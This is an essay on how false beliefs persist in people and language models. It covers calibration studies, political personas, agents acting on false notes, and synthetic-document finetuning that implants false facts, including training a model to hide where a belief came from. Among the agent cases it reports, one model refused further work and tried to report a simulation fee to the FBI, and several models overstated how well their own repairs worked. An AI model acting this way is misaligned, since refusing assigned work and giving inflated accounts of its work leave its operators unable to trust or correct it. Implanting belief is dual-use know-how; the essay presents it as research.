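In a model published in 2011 by the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler, natural selection favors overconfidence if a contested prize is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting over it. Two rivals want the prize, and each claims it only if it thinks it is stronger, but neither can judge the other's strength exactly. If only one claims the prize, that rival gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one wins.

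Overconfidence can help a contestant who claims a prize only when she thinks she is stronger than her rival. Suppose the prize is worth 10 units, each side loses 2 units in a fight, and the rival is certain to fight. A contestant who wins with probability *q* gains 10*q* − 2 units on average, so claiming the prize is worthwhile whenever *q* is above 20 percent. But this contestant claims it only when she thinks *q* is above 50 percent. If *q* is 40 percent and she judges it correctly, she passes up an average gain of 2 units. If she thinks *q* is 60 percent, she claims the prize and gets that average gain.

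Boldness is even more rewarding if the rival sometimes backs down. If the rival gives way half the time, even a contestant who would lose every fight gains 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 units on average by claiming the prize. Overconfidence is harmful when fighting does a lot of damage. If a contestant loses 8 units by fighting, win or lose, and the rival always fights, the contestant with a 40 percent chance of winning loses 4 units on average by making a claim. Overconfidence also brings no benefit if both sides can see exactly who is stronger, because the stronger one will always fight and win.

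In this model, the overconfident contestant does better because her false belief makes up for a poor rule, which is to fight when she feels stronger. A contestant who knew her true chance of winning and compared the prize with the cost of fighting would claim the prize when her chance was above 20 percent in the first case and above 80 percent in the high-cost case. She would be as bold as the overconfident contestant when boldness helps, and would avoid losing 4 units when it doesn't. The model therefore shows that selection can favor acting boldly, but that it favors a false belief only if minds are stuck with the poor rule.

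A sincere false belief could still have an advantage over a bluff if rivals are good at spotting bluffs, because someone who really thinks she will win has nothing to hide. Huffman and colleagues mention an experiment by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele in which people became more overconfident when they had a strategic reason to impress others. Confidence may also help people who struggle to make themselves work, since effort seems more worthwhile to someone who expects it to succeed. The belief is useful in the first case because the believer can't fake confidence well, and in the second because she can't rely on herself to make an effort.

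Data on the store managers provide some evidence about whether overconfidence is beneficial outside a model. The overconfident managers tended to earn higher profits but received worse customer service scores, although neither difference was statistically significant in every analysis. They also hired fewer assistant managers than the company recommended, which would reduce wage costs and might have hurt service. In a separate experiment, a manager could pay to choose which of two puzzles a worker would attempt, and earned money if the worker solved it. Overconfident managers were more willing to pay for this choice, although the two puzzles turned out to be equally hard.

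## Lasting false beliefs found in current AI systems

Researchers have asked language models to predict their own performance and compared the predictions with the results, much as in the test of the store managers. A model's wrong prediction is weaker evidence of a false belief than a manager's, because a model can write a confident sentence on any subject without relying on it for anything else.

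### When a model's answer counts as a belief

If a model believes something, the belief should show up in more than one of its answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, establishes what a model believes by asking several related questions and checking whether the answers agree. Larger models pass this check more often.

A belief should also guide choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested both requirements at once in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models about 500 cases in each of three subjects: screening patients for kidney disease, forecasting the results of social science experiments, and playing Werewolf, a party game in which one player is secretly the werewolf. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some required a probability, such as the chance that a certain player was the werewolf, and others required a decision, such as whether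 to vote that player out or accept a bet.

If one degree of belief lies behind all 16 answers, an observer should be able to estimate it from some of them and predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The weaker models were much less predictable, and their choices changed with the wording. A bet that wins two points or loses one calls for the same decision as a rule to act whenever the probability is above a third, but the weaker models often needed more confidence to bet than to act under the rule. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models, and their answer to a single plain question about the probability had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all their other answers.

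The same model can hold different beliefs in different conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two of the less capable models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning the model had just written. Some false beliefs are therefore stored in a model's weights and return in every conversation, while others last only as long as the text that contains them.

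Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal activity. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activity of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it processed statements. They used pairs of statements that differed in one detail, such as whether *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film or a romantic comedy. The probes then sorted new statements into true and false with 94 to 99 percent accuracy. This shows that the model's internal activity differs between true and false statements, but not that the difference affects what the model does.

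Even the newest models share some factual errors. In November 2026, N8 Programs tested several of them without web search for *Modern LLMs Don't Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*, asking whether Yudkowsky and Soares think current AI systems deserve moral consideration. Gemini 4 Carbon answered that the two see no obligation to such systems at all, and GPT-6 Astra said the same more guardedly. Claude Fable 5.2 answered that both men treat the question as serious. Few documents discuss the matter, so the seen-once bound would predict mistakes about it. A web search would probably correct them.

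### Models' predictions of their own success

A model can't look up how good it is at a new task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. The overestimate shrank steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

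A model can become less overconfident without getting better at predicting which tasks it will solve. If it gives every task an 80 percent chance of success, it is overconfident by 50 percentage points when it solves 30 percent of them, but its average confidence is exactly right once it solves 80 percent. A better test is how often the model gives a higher probability to a task it will solve than to one it won't. Random guessing would do this half the time. Most of the models did better than that, and the Claude models seemed to be improving, but newer and larger models in general did no better than older ones.

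Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models learn from failure within a session. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, and chose the contracts so that the model could complete only half of them. If a model estimates its chance of success at 70 percent, each contract appears to be worth 40 cents, so the model accepts them all and earns nothing on average. The models' decisions roughly matched their stated confidence, which suggests that the error lay in their estimates.

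After eight contracts, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. The store managers had at least misremembered their bad quarters, whereas these models had the full record of their failures in front of them. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its predictions only slightly, but by the fifth contract it was accepting just half of the offers, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned more with experience. They did so mainly by accepting less work, since they had become only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete. (The researchers had switched off the models' hidden reasoning for this test, which may have made learning harder.)

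Working longer on a task didn't reliably improve models' predictions of success either. On 499 multi-step software repairs, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and models that reasoned at length before each step predicted success no better than models that didn't.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar test on newer models with 100 harder repairs. After a model had finished a repair, a second copy of it reviewed the code and estimated the chance that the repair worked:

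| Model | Average prediction | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewing copy could read the code but not run it, so it never got the test result that would have exposed the error. Shown a successful repair and a failed one, it would have given the successful repair the higher probability only 51 to 58 percent of the time.

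When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs, its overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad repairs, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad repairs, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure of this difference. Asking another company's model for a second opinion would seldom have helped. Before work began, all three models made the same forecast of success or failure on 87 percent of the tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared forecasts were right.

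Models also misjudge their effect on people. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports experiments in which models rewrote politically slanted news in more neutral language and overestimated how much this would change readers' reactions. In the models' simulations, readers who trusted the media responded most, but the real readers who responded most were those who distrusted it.

These studies don't settle whether the newest models are better calibrated about their own abilities, because both sets of programming tests predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The two sets also used different tasks, so the larger errors in the 2026 figures don't show that calibration got worse.

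### Motivated reasoning without an obvious motive

Language models learn from text by people who have friends to please and customers to lose, so they could have picked up those people's habits of argument despite having no friends or customers themselves. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits by giving ten models the materials from four experiments on political opinion that originally involved 8,558 people.

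In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 energy law. Those who first learned that they would have to justify their party affiliation moved toward their party's position on the law. If models reason the same way, the conditions that raised support among people should also raise it among models. Pate and colleagues measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Of the 22 correlations they could calculate, only three were positive and statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53.

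This doesn't show that the models weighed the evidence fairly. People's support for a policy closely followed how strong they found the arguments for it, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 in the two experiments that measured this. The models' correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.77. Many models also declined to answer, and only three of the ten, all small or fairly old, gave enough answers in all four experiments. A repeat of one experiment, in which some of the models acted out demographic descriptions, didn't produce the human pattern either.

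*Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), by Saloni Dash and colleagues, found a larger effect from political personas. The researchers told eight models to answer as various kinds of people and gave them a gun-control table like the one Kahan and colleagues had used. Models with a political persona were up to 90 percent more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. This is compatible with the result from Pate and colleagues, because they mostly tested whether a cue could create a motive in a model with no assigned party.

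Kozlowski and colleagues found that a persona also changes a probe's readings from inside the network. They told Llama to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and showed it 360 statements on disputed subjects such as climate change and election fraud. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the main probe's median probability of truth was 86 percent with no persona, 98 percent with the liberal persona, and well below 50 percent with the conservative one. The probabilities for ordinary facts hardly changed. With the conservative persona, the probes still classed many conservative claims as untrue.

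Personas affect what models endorse as well as what they judge to be true. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small models to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. For plain tweets, the left-leaning and right-leaning personas differed by less than 0.1 points on average. For tweets that used slogans, insults, loaded language or appeals to fear, the right-leaning persona averaged 3.4 and the left-leaning one 2.4. The gap on news articles was about half as large. Endorsing a tweet isn't the same as believing it. The loaded tweets may also have taken different political positions from the plain ones, so their style may not explain the whole difference.

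In all these experiments, a one-sentence instruction produced the bias, and removing the instruction would remove it. The bias is therefore a poor example of a lasting false belief, and it could just be acting. Offering the persona a bet, as Smolin and Wilder did with their models, would help show whether its politics affect its choices as well as its answers. Training may leave a more durable bias. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that reinforcement can teach a model a preference that it then rationalizes in its written reasoning, even when its instructions call for the opposite.

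### False beliefs in an agent's notes

An AI agent that works for days produces more text than fits in its context window, so it typically writes itself summaries and goals to read later. If it writes down something false, it will see the error every time it rereads those notes, and the error will look like established fact.

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes a lasting false belief that the model held when an outside developer set it to play an early Pokémon game. In the game, guards block the way into a city until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, they want tea. Gemini had evidently learned about the remake, and it spent many hours looking for tea that didn't exist in its version. The report calls the general problem "context poisoning", in which false statements about the game spread through the model's goals and summaries and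 can take a very long time to undo. Gemini eventually got past the guards and finished the game. For a second run, the developer told it to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about Pokémon, which prevented several errors of this kind.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived before it had. When it couldn't stock the machine, it decided that the business had failed and declared it closed, which the simulation didn't allow. The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, which was good evidence that the business was still open, but the model took the charges for a crime and tried to report them to the FBI. For the rest of the run, it refused to trade and continued to believe that the business was closed. Backlund and Petersson found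 no clear link between such breakdowns and when a model's memory filled up, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause.

A third false belief ended when the agent adopted another one. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. It described a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, and by the next morning it was promising to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff pointed out that it had no body. The model then noticed that it was April 1 and recorded in its notes an imaginary meeting where Anthropic's security team told it that someone had modified it as a joke. After that it went back to normal work.

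People reported these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how common such errors are. The cases also involved early models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts this length at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Models could hardly have improved that much if false notes still made most long runs fail. But METR's figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, where an agent has a good chance of discovering that its notes are wrong.

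### Why open-ended work lags behind

Progress has been less clear on work that nobody can check automatically. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In one test it cites, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. METR's update contains similar results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

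This is good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. To show growth, researchers would need to score open-ended work repeatedly on the same scale, and Kapoor and colleagues have so far reported only the first results of a series they plan to repeat. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Reviewers at leading AI conferences also reject most human-written papers.

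If the gap is real, lasting false beliefs could be part of the reason. No failed test corrects an agent that wrongly thinks its research idea is good. The usual explanation, which Newsroom America repeats, is that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in mathematics and coding because a program can check the answers, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, point to a different missing training signal. They argue that some brain functions, such as judging one's own thinking, shape what people do but are hard to infer from behavior alone, so a model trained on records of behavior has trouble acquiring them.

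Checking also helps while an agent works. Consider a project with ten steps that must all go right. In a verifiable task, the agent learns at once whether a step worked and gets up to three tries at it. In an open-ended task, it gets one try and no feedback. If the tries are independent, its chance of completing the project depends on its skill at a single step as follows:

| Chance of getting a step right | Open-ended project | Verifiable project | Gap |
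|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 52% | 51 points |
| 80% | 11% | 92% | 82 points |
| 95% | 60% | 99.9% | 40 points |

In each row, the agent is equally skilled at both kinds of work, yet the gap widens before it narrows. So a widening gap doesn't necessarily mean that open-ended ability has stalled. If a false belief of the agent's spoiled every try, the tries wouldn't be independent, and even the verifiable project would fail.

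The agents' predictions could help separate these explanations. METR could ask a model how likely METR's staff are to find its proposed test useful. A low estimate for a poor proposal would suggest that the model lacks a skill but has no false belief about its work. A high estimate would point to the same overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found in software repair, where the models also lacked test results.

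### Which errors shrink as models improve

The clearest improvement in stronger models is consistency. They contradict themselves less, and changes in wording affect their decisions less. This makes it easier to say what a model believes, but a model can be consistently wrong about itself. More capable Claude models are less overconfident, and several models act more cautiously after failures. Across companies, there is no general trend in how well models distinguish tasks they can do from tasks they can't.

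The evidence for motivated reasoning comes mostly from small models. Kozlowski and colleagues found that political personas rearranged the internal relations between concepts in much the same way in eight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Size alone didn't remove the effect within that range, but the strongest current models are outside it.

Other errors have not been measured at all. No survey counts how often false notes mislead long-running agents, or how long the notes last before something corrects them. No study compares models' accuracy on facts that affect their tasks with their accuracy on facts that don't, which would show whether false beliefs accumulate when they don't affect the task. The sycophancy experiment in *Epistemic Traps* comes closest to testing for self-confirming beliefs, but it recorded choices, not beliefs. Mineault and colleagues find that standard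 benchmarks concentrate on abilities that models have already mastered and largely omit two that matter most for correcting errors: judging one's own thinking and learning over a lifetime.

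## Whether a capable agent would repair its own false beliefs

The models that overestimated their programming skill had a full record of their failures but made little use of it. A more capable agent might do better, because it would have a reason to look for its own mistakes. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal would benefit from improving itself and making its choices more rational, since errors waste resources it could spend on the goal. A chess program and a trading program have different goals, but both do better with an accurate picture of their opponents. On this view, an agent would try to find its false beliefs just as it would try to get more money or faster computers.

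The argument that a capable agent would repair its own false beliefs needs four premises, all of which must hold for the same belief. Accuracy must serve the agent's goals, the agent must be able to tell that it may be wrong, it must have some way to find the error, and the repair must be worth the effort.

### Agents that do better not knowing

Accurate beliefs don't always serve an agent's goals. An agent gains nothing by correcting an idle belief, and Caplan's voter would lose the pleasure she takes in her mistake. Some agents would also make worse choices if they knew the truth.

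Economists call it strategic ignorance when such an agent avoids information on purpose. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti, 2000) studies people who expect to give in to temptation. Suppose a cigarette tomorrow would give a smoker 4 units of pleasure, and she thinks the later harm is equally likely to be 6 units or 14. Today she weighs the pleasure and the harm equally, so she would rather not smoke in either case. But she knows that tomorrow she will count the harm at half its size.

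If she stays ignorant, she will expect 10 units of harm, count it as 5, and resist. If she learns that the harm is 14, she will count it as 7 and still resist. But if she learns that it is 6, she will count it as 3 and smoke, for a net loss of 2. Finding out therefore leaves her 1 unit worse off on average. Similarly, if the harm is really 6 and she is convinced that it is 10, she is better off keeping her false belief, because it leads her to resist.

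Knowledge can also do harm because of how other people react to it. A robber can't force a shop assistant to open the safe if she doesn't know the combination. Good's theorem about free information covers neither case, because it assumes that the agent will choose well once it knows the truth and that getting the information changes nothing else.

Greater capability would remove some of these exceptions. An agent that can commit to its future choices in advance doesn't need to stay ignorant. The exceptions are also narrow, because the agent has to know roughly which facts to avoid. On most questions that affect its choices, an agent with almost any goal would do better knowing the truth.

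### When a repair is worth the effort

Suppose an agent has a million stored beliefs, 1 percent of them false. Any given belief has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever affecting an important choice, and a false belief that does so loses the agent 1,000 units. Checking a belief takes 1 unit of effort. A check on a belief chosen at random then saves

0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.01 units

on average, a hundredth of the effort it takes. Once the agent is about to rely on a belief for an important choice, the same check saves 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units. A sensible agent would therefore leave most of its false beliefs alone and check the few that are about to matter.

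This works only if the agent notices what it is relying on. The cook with the recalled oven didn't check when the factory opened, because she felt sure the recall didn't cover her oven.

An agent has more to gain from repairing a faulty way of forming beliefs than from correcting a single false belief. If a store manager remembers bad quarters as good ones, every estimate she makes of her own ability is distorted, so fixing her memory would be worth much more than fixing any one estimate. Omohundro's argument is strongest for this kind of repair, but the agent may have to rely on the faulty method while inspecting it.

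### A machine trained to say that 222 + 222 = 555

In his arithmetical example, from his list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept being switched off with training a calculating system to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The system has already solved so many problems that its machinery reflects "the common coherent core of arithmetic". He thinks its developers might train in this one exception within a particular set of problems, but expects it to break on new problems far from that set.

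Readers of the list have worked out why the exception would be hard to maintain. If the machine packs two boxes of 222 screws and counts them all, it will get 444, and whatever process corrects its other mistakes will start to correct this one. It can also find the error without counting. Since 111 + 111 = 222, 222 + 222 must be four lots of 111, which is 444. But the machine also believes that 222 + 222 = 555, so it must conclude that 444 = 555. Subtracting 444 from both sides gives 0 = 111, and dividing by 111 gives 0 = 1, which makes all numbers equal. To avoid this, the machine has to refuse a step that it accepts everywhere else. Its method of adding numbers column by column also has no special case for 222.

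The developers would need to add a mechanism to shield the belief from all of this. They would also need to protect that mechanism, because a machine trying to find out why its counts and sums disagree might discover it.

The machine can satisfy its trainers more easily by continuing to do arithmetic correctly and learning that people who ask this question want to hear 555. It will then say 555, but order 444 tiles for two rooms that need 222 each. Its answer resembles what Bob said about the Trinity at Sunday school, which he could repeat without using it for anything else. Developers who tested the machine only by asking for the sum would think they had succeeded. To find out what it believes, they would have to give it a task in which the sum is only one step.

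### A superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5

Yudkowsky often imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work reliably. He has said that someone with that book could write a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5, so he doesn't claim that great intelligence rules out such an error. This is compatible with his other example, in which someone applies a clumsy patch to a general learning process, because here the designer knows exactly how to build the mind.

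One reader found this remark horrifying because, if even a superintelligence could be stuck with 2 + 2 = 5, then anyone's rationality depends on where they happened to start, and a person who started with the wrong self-reinforcing error could never get out. The reader added that such a mind could never use the sum in a calculation, so it would have to reach each result by a detour. When it examined its own thinking, it would have to overlook the detours or justify them falsely. It would also have to resist other minds that pointed out the mistake. Another reader replied that the horror came from setting an unrealistically high standard.

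A simpler case shows this dependence on a starting point. Most people expect a method that has failed a thousand times to fail again. An agent with the opposite rule would expect whatever has happened often to stop soon. Its predictions would fail repeatedly, but when it used the rule to predict whether the rule would fail next time, it would conclude that success was due. More intelligence wouldn't help as long as the agent relied on the rule when judging whether the rule was sound.

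Training would help, because gradient descent changes whatever produced the bad predictions without the agent's involvement. Yudkowsky's claim that training fixes a broken "belief-updater" is therefore safer than the claim that an agent would fix one by itself. A system trained to predict would lose such a crude rule early. The worry applies to subtler faults that did little harm in training and that the agent must now find without help.

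### Judging ideas by experiment and by coherence

The arithmetic machine could discover its error by counting screws or by noticing that its sums disagree. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), applies this distinction to ideas in general. People can test an idea against new outside evidence, or check whether it is plausible and consistent with itself and with what they already know. Natural selection uses only outside evidence. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper get no outside evidence, but they come out knowing more mathematics.

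Most research uses both outside evidence and judgments of coherence. Byrnes calls the evidence the fuel and the judgment of coherence "the engine and steering wheel", because researchers need ideas to decide which measurements to make and what to conclude from them. He points out that some scientists have made much more lasting progress per measurement than others. He sees some truth in the objection that subjects without clear tests, such as moral philosophy and economics, have hardly advanced in fifty years, but thinks it is greatly overstated. Coherence is probably most useful in mathematics, where a single contradiction is enough to refute a theory. In other subjects, several incompatible theories may each be coherent.

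An agent that judged coherence well could repair some errors that experience doesn't correct, without the danger of some experiments. The cook who never makes soufflés could reason that an oven that bakes everything else well probably won't ruin them. She could also see that tapping the door can't affect the bread. An engineer could estimate a safety switch's chance of failure from its parts, without waiting for a fault. But checking for coherence won't correct the cook's date for the factory, because 1950 fits with everything else she knows as well as 1960 does. It also won't help people whose sense of what is plausible is already biased toward what they want.

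An agent that finds an error still has to remove it. Byrnes points out that a person who realizes a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and that scientists delete refuted ideas from their textbooks. The models available when he wrote could keep such a correction only within a single context window, unless their developers trained them again. An agent with lasting notes can write the correction down, but if the error is in its weights, the agent will be wrong again whenever it fails to consult the note.

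### What ideal reasoning doesn't guarantee

An agent may also reason correctly and still be unable to reach the truth. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

If P(H) starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever the evidence. If it starts at one in a million, evidence can raise it. Each observation that is twice as likely if H is true as if H is false doubles the odds, so 20 independent ones raise the probability to about 51 percent. The advice to avoid starting at zero is called Cromwell's rule. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

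An agent that has never thought of a hypothesis in effect gives it a probability of zero. Evidence can't raise a probability of zero, so a misspecified model can survive any amount of evidence. A language model normally gives every possible next word some probability, so there are no strict zeros among them. But if a hypothesis has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, its odds must double about 100 times to become even, and the agent may never see that much evidence.

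An agent can easily know that some of its beliefs are false. If it holds 1,000 independent beliefs and is rightly 99 percent sure of each, it should expect about 10 to be false. The chance that all of them are true is about 0.004 percent. The agent therefore has good reason to be humble, but it can't work out from these figures which beliefs to check.

Bayesian agents can even be certain that they will escape their errors when they won't. The philosopher Gordon Belot argues this in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013). Well-known theorems show that an ideal Bayesian agent, facing a question that an endless stream of data would settle, gives a probability of 1 to eventually reaching the right answer. Belot asks what happens on the data streams to which the agent gave a probability of zero.

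Suppose a lamp flashes red or green once a second. The agent thinks it equally likely that the colors will be random forever or that the lamp will stick on green at some unknown moment. A long run of green convinces it the lamp has stuck. A single red flash then proves it hadn't, and the agent goes back to thinking the colors are probably random. Now suppose the lamp shows just enough green to convince the agent, then one red flash, then an even longer run of green and another red flash, and so on forever. The agent never settles on an answer, although before the first flash it was certain that it would.

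Belot proves that such failures are common in one mathematical sense. He calls an agent open-minded if further data could always change its current opinion. By a topological measure of size, nearly all possible data sequences prevent such an agent from settling on an opinion, yet the agent gives these sequences a total probability of zero. He concludes that, under the theorems, Bayesian agents must be arrogant.

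The lamp shows exactly as much green as it takes to fool the agent, and natural processes are seldom fitted to an agent in this way. So Belot's result doesn't imply that capable agents will often fail to reach the truth. But it shows that an agent's certainty that it will correct itself is no evidence that it will, because that certainty follows from the agent's own starting probabilities.

### Clever people and their own biases

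People recognize biases in others more easily than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. If intelligence helped agents see that they may be wrong, the blind spot should be smaller in more intelligent people. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested this in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012). They described several well-known errors, such as the neglect of base rates that makes the mammogram problem hard, and asked people how prone they and others were to each one.

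People generally rated themselves as less prone to these errors than others. This blind spot was as large in people with higher cognitive ability as in everyone else, and if anything slightly larger. People without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors.

An able person who claims to be less biased than average may sometimes be right, so part of the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others could reflect accurate self-knowledge. The gap also depends on what people think of others, and someone who admits to a bias may not know how to avoid it. But an agent that sees bias mainly in others has little reason to check its own reasoning, and greater intelligence didn't remove this tendency in people.

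### False beliefs implanted by training

To test whether AI systems can do better, researchers have begun giving language models false beliefs on purpose and then trying to dislodge them. They usually implant the beliefs through synthetic document finetuning. One model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents as if a false claim were true, and the researchers train a second model on them.

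In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in this way, one at a time, mostly in the model Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web documents. The false belief typically began to appear after 1 to 5 million tokens.

One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained model recited the figure and also used it in code for a smart oven and in estimates of how much bakeries spend on maintenance, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. By this test, the belief was more than a surface answer like the arithmetic machine's 555.

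The researchers then told the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to criticize text that agreed with the false fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Whether the beliefs survived depended on how plausible they were:

| Kind of false fact | Example | After questioning and debate | Probe trained to find implanted falsehoods |
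|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly kept | Missed all |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly kept | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly kept | Detected |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often dropped | Detected |

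The last column comes from a separate test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false facts. The probe learned to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements using the model's internal activity. When it missed a falsehood, it had found no simple sign in that activity that the model treated the claim differently from a true one. The model may still have believed the falsehoods that the probe detected, because the probe could have been picking up the style of the synthetic documents, which differed from that of ordinary text.

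Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which beliefs would take hold from the probability that the original model gave to the false answer, which accounted for about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most of their measures. We would expect this from Byrnes's distinction. An inverse cube law conflicts with much of what a model knows about planets and satellites, but a false belief about a golfer's decision conflicts with almost nothing, so reflection would give the model little reason to doubt it.

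Even when a model had the means to find an error, it didn't always use them. The model with the false law of gravity applied it when solving physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Models were also somewhat better at finding falsehoods in an answer when told that another model had written it than when told that it was their own. West and colleagues found a similar difference in people.

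Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues gave another model, Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens to reason and told it to look for contradictions. It switched between the true and false claims partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. When it did, it usually switched to the truth on blatant errors but to the falsehood on plausible ones. In one case it noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F.

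Higher stakes didn't reliably help either. When the researchers set up situations in which a false answer would do real harm, a model that was only pretending to believe a false fact often stopped pretending, but the trained models were much more likely to keep believing in subtle errors and false past events. When the researchers pointed out facts that contradicted a belief, a model often answered that the matter required a "nuanced understanding" and kept the belief.

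Outside evidence worked much better. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the models' false beliefs weakened substantially. But when it returned the false account, models that had never been trained on the falsehood tended to accept it. The models deferred to the search results more than they weighed them against what they already knew, so the correction depended on the results being true.

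These tests leave out most of the ways an agent could repair itself. Twenty million tokens of unanimous testimony is strong evidence, and a person who had read nothing else about cakes would also believe they should be baked at 450°F. A cook with that belief would burn her first cake, but the model had no way to bake one and see the result. It also couldn't change its own weights. The results show that reflection alone seldom removes a plausible false belief from these models. They are weaker evidence about an agent that acts in the world and sees what happens.

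### Clues that an agent could use

Implanted beliefs leave signs that a better-equipped agent might use to find them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied five of the same false facts, including the one about cakes. Researchers can detect what such training was about by comparing a model's internal activity before and after it. An agent would need access to an earlier version of itself to do the same. Slocum and colleagues found an easier method, which was to ask models whether they had any surprising beliefs. The models often named the implanted one, probably because the synthetic documents had used so many words for surprise. False beliefs that come from ordinary training text might not be marked as surprising.

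A false belief is also easier to catch if related beliefs stay accurate, because the agent can then notice the conflict. *What happens when you train models on false facts* looked at how far an implanted belief spreads. A model with 3 billion parameters changed related beliefs to match the false one, but also changed unrelated beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion parameters mostly left unrelated beliefs alone but didn't always adjust the related ones. Two models are too few to establish a trend. But if a more capable model made its other beliefs fit the false one, it would have fewer contradictions to notice.

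All of this depends on telling whether a model believes a claim or only acts as if it does. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which repeats some earlier experiments with synthetic documents, stresses that their usefulness depends on good measures of belief. Belief is even harder to measure when researchers train a model to hide where its belief came from, as in one of the newest experiments.

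Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any claim that appears in a marked part of its instructions. They mainly used Qwen3-8B and counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the claim without mentioning the instructions. On simple questions about claims not used in training, the original model's answers met this standard 9 percent of the time. This rose to 65 percent after training on 100 other claims and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

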